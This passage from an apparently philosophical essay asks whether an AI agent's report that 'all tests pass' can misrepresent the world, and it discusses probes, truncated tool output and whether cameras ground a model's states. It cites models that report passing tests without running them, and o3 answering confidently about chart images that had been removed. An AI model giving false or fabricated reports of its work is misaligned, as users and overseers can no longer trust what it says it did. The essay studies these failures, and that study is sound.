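A model might falsely report "All tests pass" because it failed to track the word "failed" in the test summary, or it might represent the failure correctly and still output the wrong sentence. A probe could help distinguish these cases. If the probe indicated that the activations represented a pass, and shifting them towards a failure corrected the report, this would be evidence of what Millière and Buckner call misrepresentation. If the activations already represented a failure, the internal state would be right and the report wrong,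 as in some of the pairing errors that Ravulapalli and colleagues studied.

The mistake could also happen outside the model. If the surrounding program cut off a long summary just before the line about the failure, the model might track its input perfectly and still give a false report. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such systems belongs to the model, to the model and its tools together, or to the series of actions over time. Here it seems odd to say that the model misrepresented anything, but natural to say that the agent as a whole got the result wrong. Fixing the surrounding program would make the reports more reliable, but it wouldn't make anyone answerable for them, and some philosophers think assertion requires that someone be answerable.

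### Whether a camera would help

Tool results usually reach an agent as text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera alone would not connect it with the world more directly. In their thought experiment, which they offer as a counterpart to the octopus, implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lives, and developers train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this network would have far more information about the world than a language model does. But it would still learn by predicting data that other beings had collected, so the richness of the data would not by itself make its states about anything outside the recordings.

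A model that accepts images can also answer questions about them without using them, much like a model that reports that tests pass without running them. In another test, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. According to OpenAI, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

Cameras can contribute more when training connects what a system sees with what it does. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent robots trained on images, movements and instructions together. Training then favours some internal states because they help the robot act successfully on its surroundings. A coding agent can have a similar connection without a camera if its edits affect the test results and its rewards depend on those results.

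If the question is whether the tests pass, a photograph of the screen would add nothing to the printed summary. But a tool reports only the kinds of thing that somebody designed it to report. All 48 tests might pass while a banner covers the checkout button, and an agent that could see the page might notice the banner even though nobody had written a test for it.
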